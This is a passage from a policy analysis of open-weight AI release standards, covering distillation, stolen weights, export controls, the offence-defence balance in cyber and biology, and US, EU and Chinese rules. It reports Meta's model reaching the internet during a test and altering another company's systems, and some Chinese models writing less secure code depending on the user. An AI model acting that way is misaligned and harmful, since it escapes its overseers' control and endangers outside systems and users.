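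In half a year, a software company can search its own code and repair what it finds, but a hospital cannot replace equipment that no longer receives updates. The delay also does little for defenders without access to the leading closed models, who learn what those models can find only when someone tells them. A release standard lengthens the delay only if the leading open developers adopt it. If Moonshot AI had withheld Kimi K3.1 Pro, defenders would have had more time, but only until the next comparable open model appeared.

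### Stolen weights and secret models

A release standard governs a developer's decision to publish a model, so it cannot stop someone from stealing one. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July industry letter, uses this risk to argue for openness, warning that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail" in ways outsiders cannot detect. That is true, but publishing a dangerous model makes it certain that others can get it, whereas theft is only a possibility. A government that stole the model would probably keep it for its own use, so ordinary criminals might never get it.

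Theft can also be worse than publication because a thief might take an internal version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests, or variants that evaluators trained to be as dangerous as possible. A standard can require its adopters to guard these files, but it can't stop a company that never planned to release its models from storing them carelessly.

A release standard also has no effect on governments that build models in secret. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains privately and gives only to its army and security ministry. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls on them, but his narrower point about secret models is hard to dispute.

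### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends another model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. A closed model's abilities can therefore end up in an open-weight model even though the closed model's developer released no weights. Amodei believes that industrial-scale distillation has helped bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.

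The Decoder suggested that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on cyber exploits. One plausible reason is that filters on closed models block most requests for attack code, leaving little to copy. If so, those filters also protect people from open models. The protection did not last long in this case, because Moonshot AI's next model had largely caught up with Mythos 5 by autumn.

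A release standard can include a request that adopters name the models they distilled, and a worst-case test measures the finished model's abilities regardless of their source. Preventing unauthorized distillation falls to contracts, courts and providers that notice bulk queries. The two sides of the open-weight debate disagree less about distillation than their tone suggests. The industry letter defends it as an ordinary technique but supports targeted legal action against unlawful extraction, while Amodei objects to industrial distillation operations and opposes a ban on open models. Hedlin proposes that closed developers sell American open-weight companies the right to distil their models, and such a contract could require the buyer to follow a release standard.

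### Tools attached after release

A published model can become more dangerous even if its weights never change. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation substantially understates the danger, because so much depends on a model's tools, how much autonomy it has, and its harness (the software that lets it run commands and keep working towards a goal). Booz Allen sells cyber services, so it has an interest in alarming readers, but an experiment with the Firefox browser supports the claim.

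In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model worked backwards from each fix to the flaw and built a web page that could steal a file from anyone who visited it. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The team spent more than $100,000 on preliminary tests and on building a realistic environment. After that, each successful attack cost about $1,000, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. Anyone who received the finished setup could skip the initial spending. A similar effort against Chrome cost about the same in total but failed, so good tools do not make up for every weakness in a model.

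Testers can use the best harness available at the time, but not one written later. The standard should therefore leave a margin below its threshold and require developers to repeat the main tests at fixed intervals after release. If a result is bad, developers can still warn defenders, and they should lower the maximum score at which they will release their next model.

### Whether wide access helps defenders in cybersecurity

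The industry letter makes the strongest case for wide access. Attackers will use advanced AI whatever the rules, so defenders need models "with comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Defenders also have an important advantage in software, because a repair made once can protect every user at almost no extra cost. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) adds that a mix of open and proprietary models lets defensive tools spread widely. The best practical support for this view comes from Hugging Face, which used an open model to analyse an attack in July when hosted models refused.

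The opposing case is that an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, while a defender has to find every flaw and get every user to install the patches. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. The Firefox experiment gives this argument some support, because the attacks started from the defenders' own patches.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), a supporter of open models, revisited his claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He had reasoned that GLM-5.3 crossed the same threshold in August and that little had visibly changed a month later. "Black October" followed, a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in widely used software. Lambert still thought that talk of an "actual disaster" had been exaggerated, and pointed out that an attacker with the Firefox exploit would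 still have to get victims to visit a malicious page. But he was "nervous" about his view and conceded that "fine" understated how much adapting would take.

The wave of disclosures cannot settle the argument, because each one allows a flaw to be repaired but also helps attackers exploit it until users update. A more useful figure would be the share of flaws that attackers exploit before most users have installed the repair. Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance. On present evidence, wide access probably helps organisations that repair software within days and harms those that take months, so a standard's cyber threshold should depend partly on how quickly the slower organisations can improve.

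### Whether wide access helps defenders in biology

Amodei states the case for restriction most strongly. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly use widely available materials to turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up the development and rollout of COVID-19 vaccines. Vaccines can't be distributed overnight like a software fix because they need trials, factories and an injection for each person, and giving more people a capable model shortens few of those steps.

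The best argument for access to leading models is that biological knowledge is useful mostly to people who want to cure disease. In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) acknowledge that the models' expertise could help laboratories develop new therapies as well as help attackers. Supporters of access can add that an attacker with a model's advice still needs laboratory skill, equipment and DNA, while a public laboratory in a poor country may have all of these and lack only the expert advice.

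The benefit to defenders is a serious argument for broad access to ordinary biology, but a much weaker one for the narrow set of skills that make a virus more dangerous, which few vaccine researchers need. The industry letter makes this argument only for cybersecurity and does not mention biology. Amodei wants testing before release to settle the question, but such tests measure what a model can do, not how fast a country can make vaccines. Until there is better evidence that defenders benefit, a drafter has good reason to set a lower threshold in biology than in cybersecurity.

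### Measures that reach these cases

| Case | What the standard can still do | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Hold-out developer | Give platforms and buyers a basis for refusing its models | Chip controls before training; DNA screening and faster patching afterwards |
| Stolen weights | Require adopters to store weights securely | DNA screening and faster patching |
| Distilled model | Require adopters to name its teachers and test it | Limits on bulk queries, contracts, lawsuits |
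| New tools | Leave a margin and require repeat tests | DNA screening and faster patching |
| Secret government model | Nothing | Chip controls |

Export controls work only at the right chokepoints, as Khawam argued in Lawfare in September. He opens with an example of a badly targeted control. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two hosted models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. It argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere.

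Export controls on open weights would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them. Just Security points out that this would destroy the core of open access and do little about domestic misuse.

Computer chips are a better chokepoint because a developer needs them before a dangerous model exists. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out a US rule that closes a loophole in earlier limits by requiring exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November, so its results are not yet visible.

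Earlier technology controls have a mixed record. *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) found that key technology leaks to China and that American chips have helped Chinese developers catch up. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concluded that controls can delay progress but cannot secure a lasting lead. Truth on the Market would abandon controls that fail. But a release standard also mostly just delays developers who refuse to adopt it, so achieving only delay is not a reason to dismiss chip controls. A more serious drawback is that chip controls treat careful and reckless Chinese developers alike, which gives neither a reason to adopt the standard. Amodei, who supports the controls, also says that safety testing must be global to work and that China would need to take part. Negotiators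 would have to seek the Chinese government's cooperation on testing while restricting China's access to chips.

DNA screening applies equally to hold-outs, thefts and new tools, but the MIT team's disguised orders exposed gaps in it. Governments can also weaken biological defence by accident. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that export rules meant to stop the spread of bioweapons may hinder testing AI models for biological risks, although the rules do not cover information that is already public.

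Faster patching serves the same purpose for software. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep a security fix private until it is ready to ship, move fixes from test versions to users more quickly, and avoid publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. A fix that becomes public just after one update can wait up to seven days for the next. GLM-5.3 needed at most two days to build an attack, so users could be exposed for five days or more. To close that gap through speed alone, Mozilla would have had to deliver each fix within 12 hours of publishing it.

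## Whether shared standards have changed what policymakers do

Only governments can control chip exports or make DNA screening compulsory, so a release standard would do more good if it also influenced their decisions. As of December 2026, lawmakers have borrowed heavily from companies' written safety policies, but there is little sign that any government has treated open weights more leniently because their developers followed a safety standard. Many supporters of release standards expect such leniency, on the theory that officials who see developers behaving carefully will feel less need to restrict them.

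### Four routes to influence

A standard could reduce officials' concern in four ways, each of which should leave different traces.

| Route | How it would work | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Comparable test results show officials which models are dangerous | A decision cites the results, or changes when they change |
| Commitment | Developers promise in advance to withhold a model that fails | Officials drop or delay a restriction and give the promise as their reason |
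| Ready-made text | Legislators copy the standard or refer to it | A law has matching requirements or names the standard |
| Earned exemption | Developers that comply get lighter duties | A developer loses the exemption when it stops complying |

Officials may cite a standard to justify something they had already decided, so a citation alone is weak evidence that the standard influenced them. Stronger evidence would be a government treating two similar models differently because only one developer had complied with the standard.

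### The 2024 advice to monitor open weights

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, to report on AI models with widely available weights. The NTIA asked for comments on these models in February 2024. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, submitted by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Withers (2024) suggested that rising costs and secrecy might make open models take longer to match the best models.

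NTIA reported in July 2024 that the evidence was not strong enough to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and stay ready to act. It reached this view by comparing open models with closed models and existing technology, the marginal-risk approach that Kapoor and colleagues had set out a few months earlier.

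This is the clearest American case of evidence shaping advice on open models. But the evidence came from academic research and public comments, because no shared standard existed to produce comparable test results. The advice also depended on conditions that later changed. By July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had found that open models' lag in hacking ability was shrinking, the sort of change NTIA wanted the government to watch for.

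The official US argument for openness had changed by July 2025. NTIA had not called for restrictions on open weights because evidence of harm was limited. President Trump's AI Action Plan, released that month, directed agencies to encourage open models, partly for their strategic value as potential global standards. The plan promoted them largely to compete with other countries, and better safety evidence matters less to that argument.

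### What European and state laws require

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of some open models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, along with information on its architecture and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content.

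The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, as it would for a closed model. According to the Act's preamble, openness alone is not enough to excuse such a model. Lawmakers granted the exemption for transparency, so a developer below the threshold gains nothing under it by testing more carefully. It is therefore not an earned exemption in the sense that matters here.

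The European Commission has said that for companies that sign its AI code of practice, it will focus enforcement on whether they follow the code. It can also take their commitments into account when setting fines. This benefit is modest, and it has attracted only some open developers. Mistral, a French company known for open models, signed in 2025, while Meta refused. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

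California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no exemption for open weights. Under the law, a developer deploys a model by making it available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing the weights. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to follow much the same approach. A company with little revenue and a very capable open model could therefore avoid the heaviest duties in both states.

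SB 53 is the best evidence that a standard can supply text for a law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks that tied safeguards to dangerous capabilities, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. SB 53 and the EU code then made them mandatory. California also requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national, international and industry-consensus standards, so a release standard could enter the law without a new vote.

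The law also sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. If a developer committed in its framework to withhold any model scoring above a stated limit, California's attorney general could enforce that commitment. This makes a precise standard more valuable to the public, though the company's lawyers may be less willing to accept one.

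However, most of the early frameworks came from companies that host their models, and the resulting laws don't fit open-weight models well. For example, SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the developer of an open model may never learn of one. Supporters of open release have a practical reason to write their own standard, since legislators will otherwise keep borrowing from the frameworks of companies that can see and control how people use their models.

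These texts also take different positions on marginal risk. The EU code exempts a developer from its security commitment if its model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, so each stronger open release reduces what the code requires of closed developers. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer in California therefore cannot excuse dangerous output by showing that a rival model would have provided it, and the baseline does not rise with each release.

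### The American dispute of 2026

The federal argument began with closed models. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which aimed to address catastrophic risks from AI. According to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news site 新华网, the order lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before their release. Later that month the Commerce Department briefly imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's hosted models.

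Attention turned to open weights on 16 July, when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. According to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), the model had 2.8 trillion parameters and displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard within a day. Moonshot AI published the weights on 27 July. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the administration considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of copying American research through distillation. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) notes that discussion in Washington also turned to banning or labelling open models by country of origin.

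Such a ban would have needed new legal authority. According to Cheung and Wang, a rule issued in January 2025 would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models but not for published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before it took effect and did not replace it.

The industry letter of 24 July responded to the threat of restrictions. Microsoft's copy lists more than 250 organisations, including Google and OpenAI, which held back at first and then signed over the weekend. The signatories ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They concede that nobody can recall published weights, but they do not promise to test, delay or withhold any model, so they were not offering a commitment in return for lenient treatment.

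The letter also favours "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". This is reasonable for a hosted service, whose provider can respond once harm appears. With open weights, harm may be demonstrated only after it is too late to prevent the release. Tests on a private copy could demonstrate a dangerous ability beforehand, but the signatories would have to agree that such a result counts as a demonstrated harm.

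Replying for Anthropic on 27 July, Dario Amodei rejected a ban on American businesses using Chinese models. He argued that it would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wanted mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for less capable models from start-ups and universities. He thought this was close to a consensus and cited similar recent proposals from industry. The objection about regulatory capture, raised by David Sacks and other critics, applies less well to this proposal because the rule would cover Anthropic's own models first.

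Eight days later, the White House briefed companies on a testing framework. It would not apply to open-weight models, however, according to three unnamed people familiar with the policy cited by Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. 新华网, relaying American reports, adds that developers of closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber abilities would submit them voluntarily before release. Open models might face review later if their capabilities rose sharply.

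The public still cannot check these accounts. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to release the framework, and CBS News found it still unpublished on 10 September. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described continuing uncertainty about which models the framework covered. Sources also differ on the scope of the reported exemption. Hess describes it as covering American companies' open models, while MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, understands it to include Chinese ones too.

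### Why the framework left out open models

A safety standard probably doesn't explain the exemption. No release standard had general support in the summer of 2026, and the closest American effort, the Open Secure AI Alliance, was eight days old. It published its SAFE proposal on the day of the White House briefing, and SAFE covers incidents, not release decisions. None of the accounts of the exemption mentions a condition that open developers had to meet.

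MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exemption "in part" to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. He says the campaign was meant to stop export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, but "overshot its mark" by freeing all open models from review. The exemption emerged 11 days after the letter, which is consistent with his account. But he offers no document or official statement linking the two, and the letter contains no explicit request for an exemption from testing.

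The administration may also have judged that open models were not yet dangerous enough to matter. Dahlkamp and colleagues write that open models did not offer the same advanced capabilities as the top American models, and British and American government testers found Kimi K3 well behind in hacking. If that were the only reason, a capability threshold would have been enough, because a separate exemption makes a difference only for an open model that would otherwise qualify for review. The exemption might still have reassured small developers, who would not have to work out whether an unpublished threshold applied to them.

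Competition with China best explains the decision. The administration had promoted open models for strategic reasons a year before the letter, and Kimi K3 had just increased the pressure on American developers. A review would have slowed those developers while leaving Chinese ones free to publish. Lobbying probably strengthened an existing preference. This conclusion is provisional because the published framework could contain a safety rationale that nobody has reported.

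MacCarthy's case against the exemption is stronger than his account of its origin. He points to Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2. Publishing the weights would exempt that version from review, which makes little sense because Meta would also lose the ability to shut it off.

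He is less convincing on the objection that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards. He replies that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards through distillation or fine-tuning. But the provider can at least monitor its customers and refuse suspicious training jobs. A better answer is that reviewers can test the open model with its safeguards removed, which makes the objection irrelevant.

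The argument continued through the autumn without producing a general rule. Hedlin wrote in September that what Washington should do about open weights had received surprisingly little attention. In November, Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* whether a government could implement a ban at all. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that on 2 December the Business Software Alliance was pressing lawmakers to preserve access, stressing benefits such as lower AI costs. The group evidently did not think the August exemption had settled the matter.

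### China's move towards tiered control

China has encouraged open release more consistently than any other major power, but its officials have never treated openness as the only goal. At the World AI Conference in July, President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads the speech as evidence of an unresolved tension between these goals. He observes that Chinese leaders could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and infers that they must have considered the risks acceptable.

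Some Chinese officials were already considering limits. On 7 July Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. CNAS notes that the options went as far as barring public release. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) links the talks to growing worry about the models' hacking abilities. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* gives a different but compatible motive, which was to stop Western buyers from acquiring Chinese technology and promising start-ups.

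Chinese legal scholars have proposed "tiered governance". Cheung and Wang describe one proposal that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to notify regulators. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would generally not publish technology central to national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may open, including any whose weights could help someone make biological weapons. These ideas resemble the green, yellow and red zones in the general framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Lab. As of August, the scholars' proposals had no legal force.

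On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control catalogue. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that one stated purpose was to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of that technology but only restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities.

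| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offering a restricted model abroad through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Installing a restricted model on a customer's machines abroad | Covered; simplified licensing in lower-risk cases, such as the developer's own overseas cloud |
| Releasing AI technology as open source | Covered, with automatic licensing intended to be almost immediate |
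| Sharing technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri, discusses what the draft could mean for other countries' AI sovereignty, their ability to run AI without depending on a foreign power. The think tank's summary calls the controls a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open weights. That seems right as a warning about what officials could do later, but the draft still mostly allows open releases because it gives them automatic licences. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after the draft appeared.

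The government would still gain a procedure for intervening, because officials could later replace automatic approval with real review. The commerce ministry's official notice (商务部, 2026) already requires exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies while the revision is pending. Much also depends on how broadly officials interpret the banned category of "malicious code generation" technology. A general-purpose model that can write malware might fall outside it, but a broad interpretation would let them stop an open release altogether.

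The influence of safety standards on the draft is less clear. The ministry described its approach as graded and classified management, and 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) reports that officials consulted research institutes, industry bodies and major companies. Those consulted may well have included people who had worked on Chinese safety frameworks. But in its explanation, the ministry sorts technologies by type and technical specification. It does not make automatic licensing depend on a worst-case test, so careful and careless developers would apply on the same terms. The revision also covers solar-panel manufacturing and gene therapies, which suggests that protecting Chinese industry was a large part of its purpose.

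A standard could matter more if Chinese officials become alarmed. Webster expects them to curb open releases only when security risks that developers cannot reduce outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. He adds that they might prefer measures such as filtering training data to a general ban. Officials who want such measures will need to know which ones work and how to check them, and they could learn this from a tested standard. Beijing has a reason to wait, though, since American companies are usually ahead and, several Chinese experts told Webster, would probably meet any extraordinary danger first.

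### Concerns that a safety standard cannot answer

One way to identify a safety concern is to ask whether it would remain if an American company had published the same weights. Kimi K3 might still help someone attack a hospital, but the worry about Moonshot AI's obligations to the Chinese government would disappear, along with most of the worry about American market share.

Those other concerns are substantial. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, treats open models mainly as a source of Chinese industrial dominance, helped by prices far below those of competitors. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models there in 2026.

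| Concern | Response in the United States | What a release standard could add |
|---|---|---|
| Help with attacks | Testing before release | Comparable worst-case results |
| Insecure or manipulated answers | Warnings about Chinese models | Tests of code quality and hidden behaviour |
| Chinese legal control of the developer | Limits on government purchases | Nothing |
| Distillation of American models | Possible sanctions, technical defences | A record of the models a developer learned from |
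| Low prices and lost market share | Support for American open models | Nothing |

The second row shows how the concerns can overlap. The Manhattan Institute notes that independent testers found Chinese models much easier to jailbreak than American ones, and that several wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. Testers can measure these faults in any model, so a standard should cover them, but fixing them all would not remove the developer's obligations to the Chinese government.

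Congress has mostly addressed areas where a standard adds little. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put the developers of Chinese open models on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist. Zhou saw narrower measures emerging, including procurement bans and support for domestic competitors. Industrial policy has also been inconsistent. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House's August list of 15 critical technologies left out open-weight AI.

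Even if Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had passed every test in a strict release standard, it would still have been Chinese, cheap and suspected of learning from American models. But the standard could at least have clarified the argument. Officials would have had to justify restricting a model that passed on trade or security grounds, and companies opposed to restrictions could not have dismissed concerns about a failing model as protectionism.

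### Trading legal benefits for compliance

Governments have so far asked for little in return for lenient treatment, so some proposals would make the exchange explicit. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed an exchange based on antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. The leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust claims when they cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation. In return, the proposal would require them to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

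The proposal gives the companies protection they want and gives the public a test before release. It also addresses businesses' complaint that American open models are hard to plan around because their releases are voluntary and irregular. The protection could also help drafters of a release standard, since an agreement between rivals to withhold products can raise antitrust questions. A 2004 US law limits the damages that standards organisations may have to pay in such cases, but it does not protect the companies that take part.

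The bargain's release schedule is a safety weakness. A laboratory that must release a model to keep its legal protection has a reason to look for a lenient evaluator, and Congress would face complaints whenever a promised model failed its evaluation. The law should therefore set dates for deciding whether to release a model, and let a laboratory keep its protection if the model genuinely fails. It would also need to stop laboratories from deliberately causing models to fail so they can stay closed, perhaps by having a public body choose the evaluator and requiring a safer substitute. The bargain would have little influence on Chinese laboratories, because they are not asking Congress for this protection.

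Protection from lawsuits could attract a wider group of developers, and state legislatures have already tried it in related fields. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against some data-breach claims if they follow a recognised cybersecurity framework, such as NIST's. A 2025 Texas law offers a defence to companies that follow NIST's AI risk framework and discover a violation through their own review. Both laws reward companies for following an outside framework, so they are better precedents for an earned exemption than anything governments have done specifically for open weights, though neither is evidence that compliance reduced harm.

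The value of such a defence to a developer is roughly

*p* × *L* × *r*

where *p* is the chance of a successful claim without the defence, *L* is the cost of that claim and *r* is the share of the expected loss that the defence removes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance is 1%, the claim would cost $50 million and the defence removes 80% of the expected loss. The defence is then worth $400,000. That would easily pay for the $20,000 screening test assumed earlier, but not for a worst-case test costing $1 million. If the claim could reach $500 million, the defence would be worth $4 million and the full test would be a good investment. Liability protection therefore works best on large companies with much to lose, while a volunteer project would still need a fund.

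Legislators should also make it hard for developers to earn the protection through paperwork alone. A developer should lose the protection if it released a model despite knowing of a dangerous test result, or if it tested the model only with safeguards in place. When the standard changes, the developer should have to meet the new version for its next release to keep the protection. Any such arrangement would leave some victims unable to recover their losses. This is fair only if the required tests prevent a meaningful amount of harm, and nobody has yet measured how much they prevent for open models.

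MacCarthy's alternative could also influence foreign developers. He would require every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to meet American safety requirements before it could enter the US market. Hosting platforms and cloud companies would have to refuse models that failed. People could still obtain copies abroad, but Chinese developers that want American customers would have a reason to take the tests. The condition would also give American negotiators something to offer in the dialogue on advanced AI that the US and China set up in September. It could not work with a secret framework, because foreign developers and volunteers cannot meet requirements they are not allowed to read.
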